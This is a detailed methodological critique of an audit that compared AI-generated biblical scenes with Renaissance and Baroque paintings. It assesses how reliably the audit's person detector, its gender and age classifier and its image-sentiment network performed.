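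Average precision combines the results for all thresholds. The tester lowers the threshold step by step, records precision and recall at each step, and averages the precision over the range of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, or 100 per cent. An average precision of 58 per cent does not mean that the detector finds 58 per cent of the people.

Westlake and colleagues required an overlap of 0.5. Their best network scored 43 per cent after fine-tuning (further training) on photographs, and 58 or 59 per cent after fine-tuning on art (the paper gives both figures). Part of the improvement came from training the network on more regions without people, including animals with faces and pictures with nobody in them. The detector still labelled some mammals as people, and it sometimes drew one box around several people.

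Labelled art is scarce, so Kadish and colleagues made training images from 58,672 COCO photographs in which people had already been labelled. They used a neural network to give each photograph the colours and textures of a painting. This didn't move the figures, so the original bounding boxes still fitted. A detector trained on these pictures scored 0.68 on People-Art without training on any of that dataset's images. It still failed on more abstract figures, probably because the process changed the texture of the photographed people much more than their shape.

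*Semi-supervised Human Pose Estimation in Art-historical Images* (Springstein and Althaus, 2022) then combined the labelled art with a large collection of unlabelled art. One copy of the network labelled the new pictures, and another trained on the highest-confidence labels. This raised the score to 0.74.

Meyer and colleagues tested GLIP, a detector that learned from pictures paired with text and looks for whatever the user names. With the label "person", it scored 0.56, apparently no better than the detector from 2016. But theirs is a stricter measure, which averages the results for required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. On that measure the earlier detectors score much lower:

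| Detector and training | Overlap of 0.5 | Average for 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN, photographs (2016) | 0.43 | not reported |
| Fast R-CNN, labelled art (2016) | 0.58–0.59 | not reported |
| Faster R-CNN, restyled photographs (2021) | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Transformer, photographs (2022) | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, labelled and unlabelled art (2022) | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| GLIP, pictures and text (2024) | not reported | 0.56 |

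Even figures in the same column aren't fully comparable. Springstein and Althaus used higher-resolution copies of the pictures and added images of mammals, which earlier detectors had often mistaken for people. Meyer and colleagues discarded boxes that scored below 0.25, which can only have lowered GLIP's result. The human labels are also incomplete. Kadish and colleagues found that their detector had correctly boxed some people whom the labellers had missed, and those boxes count as errors in the test.

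The looser measure is more relevant for a simple count, because a badly fitting box still adds one person. The gender and age steps need a better fit, because a face classifier can't use a box that cuts off the head.

People-Art does not closely resemble the biblical audit either. Its cubist pictures are probably harder for a detector than naturalistic Renaissance paintings. But only 520 of its 1,617 test pictures contain labelled people, with about two in each, so it is a poor test of how well a detector finds people at a crowded table.

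Detecting whether a picture contains anyone is easier than drawing a box around each person. Wilber, Fang and colleagues (2017) tested two photo-trained detectors on contemporary art in *BAM! The Behance Artistic Media Dataset for Recognition Beyond Photography* and found an average precision of about 0.89 for the presence of people. A classifier helped label the collection, which may have favoured clear cases. Still, the biblical audit's finding that most of DALL·E 2's Last Supper pictures had no detectable people is probably more reliable than its average counts.

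### Newer detectors and models that count

Some detectors now lose much less accuracy when they move from photographs to other kinds of picture. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, finds and outlines everything that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". Carion and colleagues report that it scored 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on the unusual images of COCO-O, where the older Mask R-CNN lost more than half its score. SAM 3 also gave the correct number of objects for 93.8 per cent of the pictures in CountBench, a general counting test.

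Results on art are more mixed. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) reports a test of SAM 3 on phrases from descriptions of artworks. The model returned nothing for 35 per cent of the phrases for concrete objects and 46 per cent of those for named subjects, such as a particular saint. Some of these phrases may have described things that weren't in the picture, and "person" is an easier prompt than a saint's name. SAM 3 also outlined the figure of Christ cleanly in a *Pietà*. An auditor today has good reason to try SAM 3 in place of the 2023 detector, but would still need to check it on the paintings.

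Another option is to ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, how many people a picture shows. *VQArt-Bench* (Alfarano, Venturoli and Negueruela del Castillo, 2025) tested fourteen such models on multiple-choice questions about artworks, where guessing would score 25 per cent. One question was how many companions were with Diana, and the options were three, four, five and six. Gemini 2.5 answered 66 per cent of the counting questions and 71 per cent of all questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 59 per cent of the counting questions and 64 per cent of all questions correctly.

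Counting is also difficult outside art. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports frequent miscounts in very simple images, especially those that mixed several types of object. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results are a reason to test a current model's counting but don't show that it will fail. A count alone would also be of limited use to the biblical audit, because its next step needs a box around each figure.

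### Thirteen at the table

Makimei and colleagues give one example of Detectron2 missing people in a generated image. It found twelve people in a Last Supper by Midjourney, but the audit gives the true number as fourteen in the text and thirteen in the picture's caption. If all twelve detections were correct, Detectron2 missed one or two people.

It isn't immediately clear whether people or a detector counted the figures in the paintings. The researchers say they used a survey of about fifty people as the baseline, but the published averages look like a detector's output. They fit whole-number counts, including a zero for one *Sacrifice of Isaac*, and fifty people are unlikely to have agreed that the painting showed no one.

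The detector found an average of 9.6 people in the five Last Supper paintings, or 48 in total. Only two sets of counts fit both this average and the published standard deviation of 2.7928: 5, 9, 11, 11 and 12, or 7, 7, 9, 12 and 13. The detector therefore found thirteen or more people in at most one of the paintings.

Leonardo's Last Supper shows the thirteen people of the story. If all five paintings did, they would contain 65 people, and a total of 48 detections would fall short by 17, or about a quarter. This is a rough estimate because the number of figures varies. Tintoretto's version, for instance, also has servants and angels. The detector could also have missed more than 17 people, because any false boxes would have raised the total.

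The detector presumably undercounted people in the generated pictures too, but not necessarily to the same extent. Makimei and colleagues suggest that Midjourney's detailed faces made its figures easier to detect, particularly in groups and when faces were partly hidden. Some of Midjourney's lead on the Last Supper may therefore reflect clearer drawing rather than more people. Only counting the figures by hand, in both Midjourney's pictures and those from the other generators, could separate the two explanations.

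### The workers on the tower

The undercount is far greater for the Tower of Babel. The detector found an average of 2.6 people in the five paintings, and given the separate figures for men and women, the individual counts must be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7. One of the five is Pieter Bruegel's painting of 1563, which has a king and stonemasons in the foreground and hundreds of tiny workers on and around the tower. The detector counted at most seven people in it, so it missed nearly all of them.

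Their small size is probably the reason. In a picture 1,000 pixels high, a worker who takes up one per cent of the height is ten pixels tall and perhaps four wide, or about 40 pixels in all. In COCO's evaluation, objects under 1,024 pixels count as small. Springstein and Althaus found that their photo-trained detector had an average precision of 0.0075 for small figures in People-Art, compared with 0.33 for large ones. They had left small boxes out of the training, which probably lowered the score for small figures, but their art-trained detectors reached only 0.05 to 0.07.

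An auditor could enlarge the paintings, cut them into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each tile. That would find more workers, but it would cause a problem with the audit's scoring rule, which scales scores by the largest count in any picture. Suppose the Babel paintings really average 200 people and the most crowded picture has 400. Midjourney, with 3.14 people, would score 0.492, and DALL·E 2, with almost none, would score 0.500. Accurate counts would make both generators look very different from the paintings but give them almost the same score.

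The audit's count for Babel is better understood as the number of large, clear figures in the picture than as the total number of people. Comparing images by this count might still be reasonable, since foreground figures matter to a composition.

### Who counts as a person

Even a careful human needs to define what to count in a painting. Michelangelo's panel of Adam and Eve on the Sistine ceiling shows both the temptation and the expulsion, so each of them appears twice. It also shows a serpent with a human upper body and an angel driving the couple out. The count is two if we count distinct people, four if we count human figures, and six if we count every figure that a detector might plausibly label "person".

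Makimei and colleagues left supernatural beings out of their automated analysis, but the detector could still box an angel as a person. The numbers they report for Eden fit only the counts 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, so the detector found three people in two of the paintings, although the story has only two people. Michelangelo's repeated figures could explain one of these extra detections, and the other is probably an angel or a false box.

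Collections of labelled art don't establish a standard way to count people, because they follow different rules. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) notes that DEArt uses broad classes such as "people", while IconArt has a separate class for angels, which makes up about a fifth of its labels. The labellers of SAM 3's training pictures could draw a single outline around a group of small objects that were hard to separate, so a distant crowd might count as one object.

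A labelling rule can also make a detector look worse than it is. Springstein and Althaus labelled at most four figures per picture in their PoPArt collection, and only those with a recognisable body. Their photo-trained detector had an average recall of 0.80 on this collection but an average precision of only 0.23. Many of the boxes counted as false may have contained figures that the rule left out.

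For biblical paintings, an auditor could count human figures, angels and statues separately, and decide in advance how to treat a distant crowd. Which figures to include depends on the question. Someone checking a Last Supper against the text needs to count Jesus and the disciples, while someone comparing how crowded two pictures look should probably include the servants and angels. The same rule has to apply to the paintings and the generated images.

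### Figures that disappear from later steps

A person the detector misses gets no gender or age and is left out of the counts. In the audit's results for the paintings, the average numbers of men and women add up exactly to the average number of people in every story. For the Last Supper, for example, 7.6 men and 2.0 women make 9.6 people. Every detected figure therefore evidently received a gender, including any angel or false detection.

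The detector is more likely to miss some kinds of people than others, which biases the estimated shares of men, women and children. Random misses would not cause this bias. Suppose a painting of the finding of Moses shows five women and a baby, and the detector finds 90 per cent of women and 20 per cent of babies in such pictures. On average it would find 4.5 women and 0.2 babies. Children are 17 per cent of the people in the painting but would be only 4 per cent of the people in the results, even with a perfect age classifier.

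This may partly explain why the audit found no children in its five Moses paintings. The published results don't show whether the detector missed the babies or the age classifier mislabelled them. A lower detection threshold or a larger image might recover a missed baby but wouldn't correct a wrong age.

Hidden faces cause a similar loss. In Cornelis van Poelenburg's *Expulsion from Paradise* of 1646, a grieving figure hides his face, and Makimei and colleagues suggest that such men help explain why women seemed to outnumber men in the Eden results. But their table shows more men than women in the Eden paintings, with an average of 1.4 men and 0.8 women. They also observe that men in the generated pictures almost never hide their faces. If hidden faces do make detection less likely, the audit would miss more men in the paintings than in the generated images, and the missed men would include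 some of the most expressive figures in the scene.

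## Assigning gender and age to depicted people

The biblical audit uses a second network to label the gender and age of each detected figure. Most such networks are designed for modern photographs of a single face, but the audit applies its network to painted apostles, angels and stonemasons.

### From a face to a label

Before a face network can label anyone, other software has to find the face, rotate it until the eyes are level, and cut it out so that it fills a small square. Researchers call this alignment. A standard formula then turns the network's scores for the labels into shares that add up to 1:

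share of label k = e^(score of k) / Σ e^(score of each label)

If "female" scores 0.2 and "male" scores 0, the shares are 0.55 and 0.45, and the figure counts as female. A much higher "female" score would have the same effect on the count. A network with only two labels always outputs one of them, so it also assigns a gender to a figure seen from behind, or to a curtain that the detector mistook for a person.

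Age networks usually work the same way, but each label is a range of years, or age band.

The audit's network comes from *Age and Gender Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Levi and Hassner, 2015). Levi and Hassner kept it small because they had few labelled photographs to train it on. The photographs came from Adience, a collection of about 26,000 pictures from Flickr albums, showing 2,284 people. Adience has eight age bands, with gaps between them: 0–2, 4–6, 8–13, 15–20, 25–32, 38–43, 48–53, and 60 and over.

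On Adience faces it was not trained on, the 2015 network labelled gender correctly 85.9 per cent of the time but chose the correct age band only 49.5 per cent of the time. About 85 per cent of its age labels were either correct or one band away. Later networks have done much better on the same collection, and two online leaderboards list best scores of 97.39 per cent for gender (Papers With Code 2's *Levi_Hassner CNN (single crop, caffe)*) and 84.91 per cent for age (HyperAI's *Age And Gender Classification On Adience Age*). An auditor today has little reason to use the 2015 network, even for photographs.

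### How the audit's description differs

Makimei and colleagues name ImageNet as the network's training data. ImageNet labels things such as dog breeds and vehicles, not people's gender and age, so a network couldn't have learned either task from ImageNet alone. If this is only a mistake in the description, it doesn't change the scores, but it does affect the explanation of the errors, because the researchers suggest that the network learned from ImageNet to associate long hair and robes with women. If the network learned from Adience, the more likely source of that association is a shortage of long-haired men in its Flickr snapshots.

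The audit's age groups also don't match the network's bands. The researchers use the midpoint of the predicted band as the person's age, then sort people into ten groups, beginning with 0–10 and 11–19. If they used the original eight bands, and if the other groups are also decades, nobody could be placed in the thirties group, because the midpoints jump from 28.5 to 40.5. A man who looks 35 would be counted as in his twenties or forties.

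The gaps between the age bands matter because the audit compares the number of people in each group. If a painting and a generated picture each show a man of about 35, and the network assigns one to 25–32 and the other to 38–43, the audit would find a difference in two age groups even though a viewer would see both men as the same age. The bands may also help explain why people in their twenties were the most common group in every generator's pictures of Eden, because 25–32 is the nearest band for anyone who looks between about 23 and 35.

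Random errors add to the problem by giving different labels to figures of the same age. Suppose a network assigns a face to the right age band half the time and to each neighbouring band a quarter of the time. If its errors are independent, two faces of the same apparent age will get different labels 62.5 per cent of the time (1 − (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²)).

The most serious mismatch may be in the images given to the network. According to the audit, the detector's boxes "are then used" to estimate age and gender, and those boxes surround whole bodies. The network takes a square image of 227 by 227 pixels. If a standing figure fills the height of that square, the head is only about 30 pixels high, and the rest is clothing and background. A tall box would also have to be stretched or padded to make it square. In a crowded Last Supper, one disciple's box could include part of another's face.

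Two details support this reading of the audit. Every detected figure in the paintings received a gender, although a face detector would probably have failed on at least a few of them. The researchers also found that robes made the network more likely to label a man female, and an aligned face crop would show very little of a robe. But they discuss face detection elsewhere in the audit, so they may have cropped the faces without describing that step. Their published code should show whether they did.

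Framing can make a large difference to accuracy. *age gender race prediction*, a developer's notes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that FairFace chose the right age band for about 59.7 per cent of faces in its own validation data, but only 28.2 per cent in another collection without its usual alignment. The developer attributes some of this drop to framing, though the two collections also differ in other ways.

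An auditor could avoid the problem by looking for a face inside each person box, aligning it, and recording "no usable face" where there isn't one. The network would then get the right kind of picture, but the audit would leave out figures who hide their faces.

### Testing the labels on the paintings

The audit's results for the reference paintings can be used to test the gender labels, because the stories largely determine who the figures are. The table converts the published averages into totals for the five paintings of each story.

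| Story | Labelled male | Labelled female | Figures in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eden | 7 | 4 | Adam and Eve |
| Babel | 3 | 10 | Builders |
| Isaac | 4 | 4 | Abraham, Isaac and an angel |
| Last Supper | 38 | 10 | Jesus and twelve male disciples |
| Moses | 10 | 7 | Pharaoh's daughter, her maidens, Moses' mother and sister, and the baby |

The five paintings of the Last Supper give the clearest result. The published average and standard deviation fit only one set of counts for figures labeled female: one in one painting, two in each of three paintings, and three in another. Tintoretto's version includes a woman carrying a dish, so some of its female labels may be right. The other four, by Leonardo, Holbein, Rubens and Juan de Juanes, show only men, so any female labels there are wrong.

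The audit doesn't identify which counts belong to Tintoretto, but whichever they are, the other four paintings have between seven and nine female labels, or 19 to 22 per cent of their detected figures. The network therefore mislabelled about one man in five, compared with about one person in seven on Adience.

Some of these labels are probably for the apostle John. Painters traditionally showed John as a young man with long hair and no beard, and some modern viewers take Leonardo's John for a woman.

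The Babel labels are probably much worse. The published data imply that the network labelled all seven detected figures in one painting female. The large figures in paintings of the tower are mostly stonemasons, or a king and his attendants, so most of the ten female labels are likely to be wrong. Many of the faces are also tiny, so the network has little to use except clothing and posture.

The Isaac paintings are harder to judge. The network labelled one figure female in each of four paintings, and only the individual boxes would show whether that figure is an angel or Isaac. A viewer might well agree with the label for an angel, since painters often gave angels soft features and long curls, but it would be wrong for Isaac, who is a boy.

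In the Moses paintings, the network seems to make the opposite error. The story has mostly women, but the network labelled ten figures male and seven female. Some of the male labels may be correct, as Veronese included male attendants and the baby is a boy. Still, men are unlikely to outnumber women in these five paintings, so the network probably labelled several women male.

Makimei and colleagues report that long hair, robes and headscarves tended to make the network label men female, and they report no opposite tendency. They noticed this especially for Eden, Isaac and the Last Supper. The explanation fits the Last Supper well and may fit Babel, but it can't account for women labelled male. Eve appears in all five Eden paintings, but the published figures imply that the network labelled nobody female in two of them. Either the detector missed Eve or the network labelled her male.

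The errors do not all go in the same direction, so reducing every female count by the same proportion would improve the results for the Last Supper but worsen those for Moses. Each story would need its own correction, and five paintings are too few to estimate one reliably.

The wrong labels also change which pictures get a good gender score. Before the audit divides by the largest count, a generated Last Supper with no figures labelled female differs from the five paintings by an average of 2.0 females, while one with exactly two differs by only 0.4. A generator therefore scores better if the network mislabels two of its disciples than if it labels them all correctly.

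### The generated Last Suppers

The same method may not give a reliable estimate of the network's error rate on the generated pictures. The table gives the share of detected figures labelled female in the Last Suppers. It leaves out DALL·E 2, which drew almost no people, and three Stable Diffusion variants (CV, PH and SAI) whose published numbers appear to contain copying mistakes.

| Source | People per picture | Share labelled female |
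|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 8.1 | 14% |
| SG | 5.6 | 18% |
| DA | 2.6 | 19% |
| Paintings | 9.6 | 21% |
| RW | 3.6 | 27% |
| NS | 2.2 | 34% |

These shares are only rough error rates, because a generator may actually have drawn women. It may not follow the story, and the researchers found that most pictures didn't reflect the passage's mention of "the twelve". NS, which imitates the style of Studio Ghibli's animated films, has the highest share. Its pictures may contain more women than the others, or more smooth-faced men whom the network labels female. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

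The researchers did check the labels on the Midjourney picture in which the detector found twelve people. The network wrongly labelled three of them female, including the central figure, who is presumably Jesus. That is an error rate of 25 per cent, while Midjourney's overall female share is only 14 per cent. One picture is too few to estimate the average error rate, but the check shows how easily a person could measure it by reviewing the labels behind these shares.

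If nearly all the figures in Midjourney's Last Suppers are men, the network mislabels them less often than it mislabels painted men, perhaps because their faces are clearer or more of them have beards. Part of the difference between Midjourney and the paintings would then come from the network's errors.

### Accuracy on generated images

Newer models can label the gender of generated people very accurately, at least in simple pictures. Luo and colleagues tested CLIP and four other models on their 1,000 hand-labelled images of people of both sexes and a range of races and ages.

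| Model | Sex, % correct | Age, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 37.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4 | 69.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2 | 32.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100 | 61.5 |
| InternVL | 100 | 82.1 |
| InternVL, fine-tuned | 100 | 95.2 |

All except CLIP are vision-language models. The fine-tuned version of InternVL had extra training on labelled photographs of faces from the FairFace collection.

Age was much harder for the models to label than sex, even though they had only three groups to choose from: up to 30, 31 to 60, and over 60. If the groups were equally common, guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time. CLIP was barely better than that. MiniCPM-V-2 was no better, despite labelling sex correctly in 98.2 per cent of the images. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that labels sex accurately will also label age accurately.

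The perfect scores for sex apply only to the main subject of each picture. Luo and colleagues don't treat the labels as a replacement for expert judgement when a picture is ambiguous or shows several people. A Last Supper has thirteen people, many of them partly hidden, and the 1,000 images were not a test of labelling people in ancient dress.

They left out older face classifiers, arguing that these can't locate the intended person and confuse that person with a crowd in the background. The criticism is relevant to the biblical audit if its network received whole-person boxes. It is less convincing for a network given a well-cropped face, because cropping removes most of the crowd.

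Face networks can also fail badly on a clear, single face. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion. Their prompts asked for a front photo of a man or woman of a stated race, usually with a trait such as "happy", "unhappy", "intelligent" or "unintelligent". They cropped the pictures to the face and ran three gender classifiers on them.

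The classifiers usually labelled men correctly whatever the trait, but their accuracy on women varied enormously. These are the results for women from the older version, Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Trait in the prompt | InsightFace, % correct | DeepFace, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 84.8 | 68.7 |
| Unhappy | 28.5 | 11.3 |
| Intelligent | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Unintelligent | 32.8 | 18.5 |

FairFace did much better, and its lowest score was 91.3 per cent, for "unhappy" women. The problem remained with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where InsightFace was right for 12.3 per cent of the "unhappy" women and DeepFace for 9.7 per cent.

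Doh and colleagues took the correct gender from the prompt, so some of the apparent errors may be the generator's. But the generator's errors can't explain most of DeepFace's. For the older version's "unhappy" women, FairFace's label matched the prompt on 91.3 per cent of faces and DeepFace's on 11.3 per cent, so on at least 80 per cent of the faces only FairFace's label matched. Human labels would show how many of the remaining faces were ambiguous.

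Errors of this size can create a false finding of bias. When the prompt named no trait, DeepFace correctly labelled 51.1 per cent of the women and 99.6 per cent of the men from the older version. If a generator drew equal numbers of such women and men, DeepFace would label only 26 per cent of them as women.

These errors are the opposite of those in the Last Suppers, where the audit's network labelled men female. Doh and colleagues describe the newer version's "unhappy" women as older-looking, less groomed and without make-up. Gender networks may have learned to associate make-up and smiles with women. If so, they would be more likely to mislabel a grieving Eve or an elderly woman in a painting as male, though only a test on paintings could confirm this.

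Errors in individual labels might not matter much once an auditor averages over many pictures. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) compared automated and human-corrected labels on 540 Stable Diffusion 2.1 pictures of people in six occupations. Each prompt named one of six races. A captioning model labelled gender, with DeepFace as a fallback, and DeepFace estimated age. A person then reviewed and corrected the labels.

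For each race and occupation, Yamani and Baslyman scored how well the pictures covered a range of ages and both genders. The scores from the automated and human-corrected labels had a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean an identical order. They concluded that the automated labels could replace the human-corrected ones in this context.

But correcting the labels changed which groups scored lowest. With automated labels, the lowest averages were for pictures of Black and Caucasian people, at 0.57 and 0.59. After correction, the lowest were for Indian and Middle Eastern people, at 0.54 and 0.55. Anyone using the automated labels to find the groups that the generator represented worst would have picked the wrong ones. The correlation may also make the automated labels look better than they are, because the reviewer started from them and changed an age only if it seemed wrong by more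 than five years.

### Whether a depicted person has a gender

All these accuracy figures assume that there is a correct label. A photographed person has a gender identity and a date of birth, so a classifier can be wrong about either. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues point out in *Stable Bias*, a 2023 audit of three image generators, that the invented people in generated pictures have no inherent gender or ethnicity. They have no date of birth either, so there is no fact about their gender or age against which to check a classifier's label.

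Luccioni and colleagues also point out that viewers still interpret features of these figures as social markers. Perceived gender and age are therefore measurable. If 45 out of 50 people say that a generated figure looks like a woman, an auditor can test a classifier against their judgment. Perceived gender and age may be enough for an audit of stereotypes, since a set of pictures in which every engineer looks male can influence viewers whether or not the engineers exist.

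The reply works less well for non-binary people. Luo and colleagues used only two labels because they didn't think anyone could reliably infer a non-binary gender from appearance alone. That limit is reasonable, but it means their audit would report no non-binary figures whatever the generators drew. An "unclear" option, like the one Girrbach and colleagues offered their model, avoids forcing every figure into one of two groups, but it groups faces that are too blurred to judge with clear but androgynous ones.

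In religious art, a figure's identity can also differ from its appearance. Suppose 30 out of 50 viewers say that Leonardo's John looks like a woman. The majority label for perceived gender would then be "female", but John is still a man in the story. An auditor should use the viewers' label to judge whether two pictures look alike, but needs someone who can recognise John to judge whether a picture shows Jesus and twelve male disciples. The network's error rate of about one man in five is measured against the story, and would probably be lower if it were measured against viewers' impressions.

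Age has the same difficulty. Painters usually show Isaac as a boy or a youth, while one Jewish tradition holds that he was 37 at the time of the sacrifice. An age network could estimate how old a painted Isaac looks, but it couldn't determine which age is correct.

Perception also depends on the viewer. Someone used to seeing men in long robes may be less likely to treat a robe as a sign of a woman than someone who has mostly seen men in trousers. The roughly fifty people whom Makimei and colleagues surveyed disagreed about the gender and age of some painted figures. The researchers averaged the answers, but an average can hide why viewers disagreed. If half the viewers call a figure a woman, all of them might be unsure, or two confident groups might have different ideas of how men dress.

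### Audits without gender labels

Luccioni and colleagues tried to measure bias without assigning a gender to anyone. In one method, they asked a vision-language model, "What word best describes this person's appearance?" Only about 46 per cent of the answers contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman". When a captioning model described the same kinds of pictures in full sentences, about 98 per cent of the captions contained one. A forced choice between two labels would have assigned a gender to every picture, including the many for which the first model's answer contained no gendered word.

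However, asking an open-ended question doesn't remove the model's assumptions. Fewer than 1 per cent of the captions used a neutral word such as "person", and none used "non-binary". The method also excludes part of the sample, because the shares of men and women come only from the answers that mention gender.

Their main method does not label the audited pictures by gender. They first generated 2,040 portraits from 68 prompts, which combined 17 descriptions of ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person". A neural network converted each portrait into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm sorted the portraits into 24 groups of similar pictures. They then generated portraits of people in 146 occupations and assigned each one to the group it most resembled.

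The results show which kinds of portrait a generator tends to produce. Just over 40 per cent of the occupation pictures fell into one group, whose portraits came mostly from prompts for white men or people of unspecified gender. The groups can also capture combinations of gender and ethnicity that an audit would miss by measuring the two separately.

A drawback of the method is that it can't directly answer the question most readers would ask, such as what percentage of a generator's lawyers are women. Its groups don't correspond to genders. One group, for example, contains portraits from prompts for both women and non-binary people.

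To compare the generators with US employment figures, Luccioni and colleagues had to combine the groups of pictures in which "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms. For occupations in which women hold about 47 per cent of the jobs, these groups contained 32 per cent of the pictures by Stable Diffusion 1.4, 23 per cent by Stable Diffusion 2 and only 6 per cent by DALL·E 2. The differences are large enough to be informative, but the comparison reintroduces an approximate gender label for whole groups of pictures.

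The method would be difficult to use on the biblical paintings. It assigns each picture to a single group, so it can't describe a scene with several men and women. It also still relies on a pretrained network to measure similarity. The original groups came from photographic portraits of people at work, and the method might put a painted apostle in one of them because of a dark background rather than his face. An auditor could build new groups from generated pictures in a Baroque style, but would then be sorting the real paintings by how closely they resemble a generator's imitations.

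## Scoring the sentiment of an image

The audit's sentiment network gives the whole picture a single score from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), without needing to find any people in it. This score is harder to check than a count of people, because viewers can disagree about a painting's mood without any of them being wrong.

### A network trained on Twitter photographs

The network comes from *From Pixels to Sentiment* (Campos, Jou and Giró-i-Nieto, 2016). Campos and colleagues started with CaffeNet, which recognises 1,000 kinds of object, such as teapots and ping-pong balls. They replaced its last layer, which scored the objects, with one that had two outputs, "positive" and "negative", and continued the training on 1,269 photographs from Twitter. These were far too few to train CaffeNet's 60 million or so internal numbers from scratch.

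Five crowd workers, all living in the United States, labelled each photograph positive or negative, with no neutral option. All five agreed on 880 photographs (69 per cent), and the network's accuracy on these was 0.830. Accuracy fell to 0.787 on photographs where at least four workers agreed, and to 0.749 on the whole collection, where at least three always agreed because there were only two labels.

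These figures describe photographs that people posted on Twitter. The study included no paintings, so it gives no accuracy for them.

Even for photographs, accuracy does not test whether the differences between scores are meaningful, and the audit relies on those differences. Accuracy measures only whether each score falls on the correct side of 0.5. A positive photograph counts as correct at either 0.55 or 0.95, but the audit would treat two photographs with those scores as 0.40 apart.

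Scores near 0.5 are especially hard to interpret. The score is the network's confidence that a picture is positive, and its training included no neutral pictures. A score of 0.5 could come from a neutral picture, from one with both positive and negative features, or from one unlike anything in the training photographs. In the audit, the Babel paintings had an average score closer to 0.5 than the generated pictures did, and any of these could be the reason.

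Campos and colleagues also report that the network seemed unable to tell a campfire from a burning building, and that its output depended mostly on the main object in a picture and too little on the context. Context is essential in the story of Isaac, where a father holding his son might look affectionate if not for the knife.

### Four meanings of sentiment

Caravaggio's *Sacrifice of Isaac*, one of the audit's paintings, shows how many things "sentiment" can refer to. Isaac looks terrified, but the story ends well because an angel stops Abraham and a ram dies in the boy's place. A viewer might feel horror, relief or admiration for Caravaggio's skill. The canvas is mostly dark, with strong light on the figures.

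Each of these needs a different measurement. An auditor could ask people to judge the expressions on the faces, ask someone who knows Genesis about the story, or survey viewers about their own feelings. The auditor can measure brightness by averaging the pixel values, which doesn't require a neural network.

Mohammad and Kiritchenko collected emotion labels for 4,105 artworks in *WikiArt Emotions* (2018). They distinguish what the painter wanted to convey, what the depicted figures feel and what the observer feels. They asked people to select every emotion a work brought to mind. The example in their instructions was an elephant defending her calf from a lion, which might suggest the mother's fear and anger as well as the viewer's admiration. A single score from negative to positive can't represent this mix of emotions.

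Campos and colleagues wanted to predict the viewer's response. The audit is less clear about which meaning of sentiment it uses. Makimei and colleagues admire the intense expressions in Midjourney's pictures and say the sentiment network can't capture them because its only input is pixels. But that is true of every image network, including those that recognise facial expressions. Image size is a more likely obstacle, because the network takes an image only 227 pixels wide. Thirteen people sitting side by side would each get about 17 pixels of that width, and their faces fewer.

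### The effect of brightness

Makimei and colleagues use the Caravaggio to illustrate how the network tends to score brighter pictures as more positive. The painting shows a violent scene, but its bright spots move the score from negative towards neutral. Much of the light falls on Isaac's bare skin, so the most frightening part of the scene may be raising the score.

They had chosen Renaissance and Baroque paintings partly because they expected features such as Baroque contrast to suit automatic analysis. But strong contrast may make this network's sentiment score less reliable.

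Brightness has some connection with mood. In *Beyond Vision-Language Models*, Mai, Nguyen and Takeda (2026) calculated which visual features went with which emotion in part of EmoArt, a collection of paintings labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. "Sad" went with dark and muted colours, while "alarmed" went with strong contrast and harsh or dramatic light. The pattern may partly reflect how GPT-4o tends to label paintings, but it suggests why a rule that brighter means happier would fail on Caravaggio, whose bright areas are part of what makes the scene alarming.

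The audit reports the brightness effect but not its size. A simple control could measure it: an auditor would copy each of the 25 paintings at 70, 85, 115 and 130 per cent of its original brightness, change nothing else, and score the copies. If a 15 per cent change in brightness typically moved the score by 0.05, the lighting or the quality of a museum's photograph could affect the score by more than most of the differences between generators.

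A darker copy might also feel gloomier to people, so the auditor should ask viewers to rate the copies too. The network's score is misleading to the extent that it changes more than the viewers' ratings do. The auditor could also adjust the generated pictures to the same average brightness as the paintings and rank the generators again. If the order changed, the original ranking partly reflected brightness.

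### Comparing patches

Campos and colleagues made an eight-by-eight map, like the one in the audit's patch comparison, by enlarging the picture to 451 pixels across and scoring 64 patches, each 227 pixels across. Each patch covers about a quarter of the picture's area, and neighbouring patches overlap heavily because they start only 32 pixels apart.

If the audit kept these settings, the centre of the picture affects all 64 patch scores, while a corner affects only one. A bright figure in the centre could therefore raise every score on the map. The map also doesn't show how much each patch contributes to the whole-picture score, because that score is not the average of the 64 patch scores.

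The audit compares patches at the same position, so a difference in composition can outweigh a difference in mood. Suppose, ignoring the overlap, that every patch in the left half of a painting scores 0.3 and every patch in the right half scores 0.7. A mirror image would have the same mixture of scores but differ from the painting by 0.4 at every position. A blank grey picture that scored 0.5 everywhere would differ by only 0.2, so it would count as closer to the painting than the mirror image.

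Layout is worth comparing, but it should have its own score. To compare mood alone, an auditor could sort each picture's 64 values from lowest to highest before subtracting one picture's values from the other's. In the example, the mirror image would then match the painting exactly, while the grey picture would still differ by 0.2.

### What the audit's differences mean

The generators' sentiment scores range from about 0.10 (Midjourney on Eden) to 0.19 (DALL·E 2 on Babel). The table shows how much the generators differed from one another on the other four stories.

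| Story | Most similar | Least similar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babel | Midjourney, 0.152 | DALL·E 2, 0.191 | 0.039 |
| Isaac | Midjourney, 0.167 | DA, 0.190 | 0.023 |
| Last Supper | Midjourney, 0.149 | DALL·E 2, 0.174 | 0.025 |
| Moses | SAI, 0.140 | DALL·E 2, 0.186 | 0.046 |

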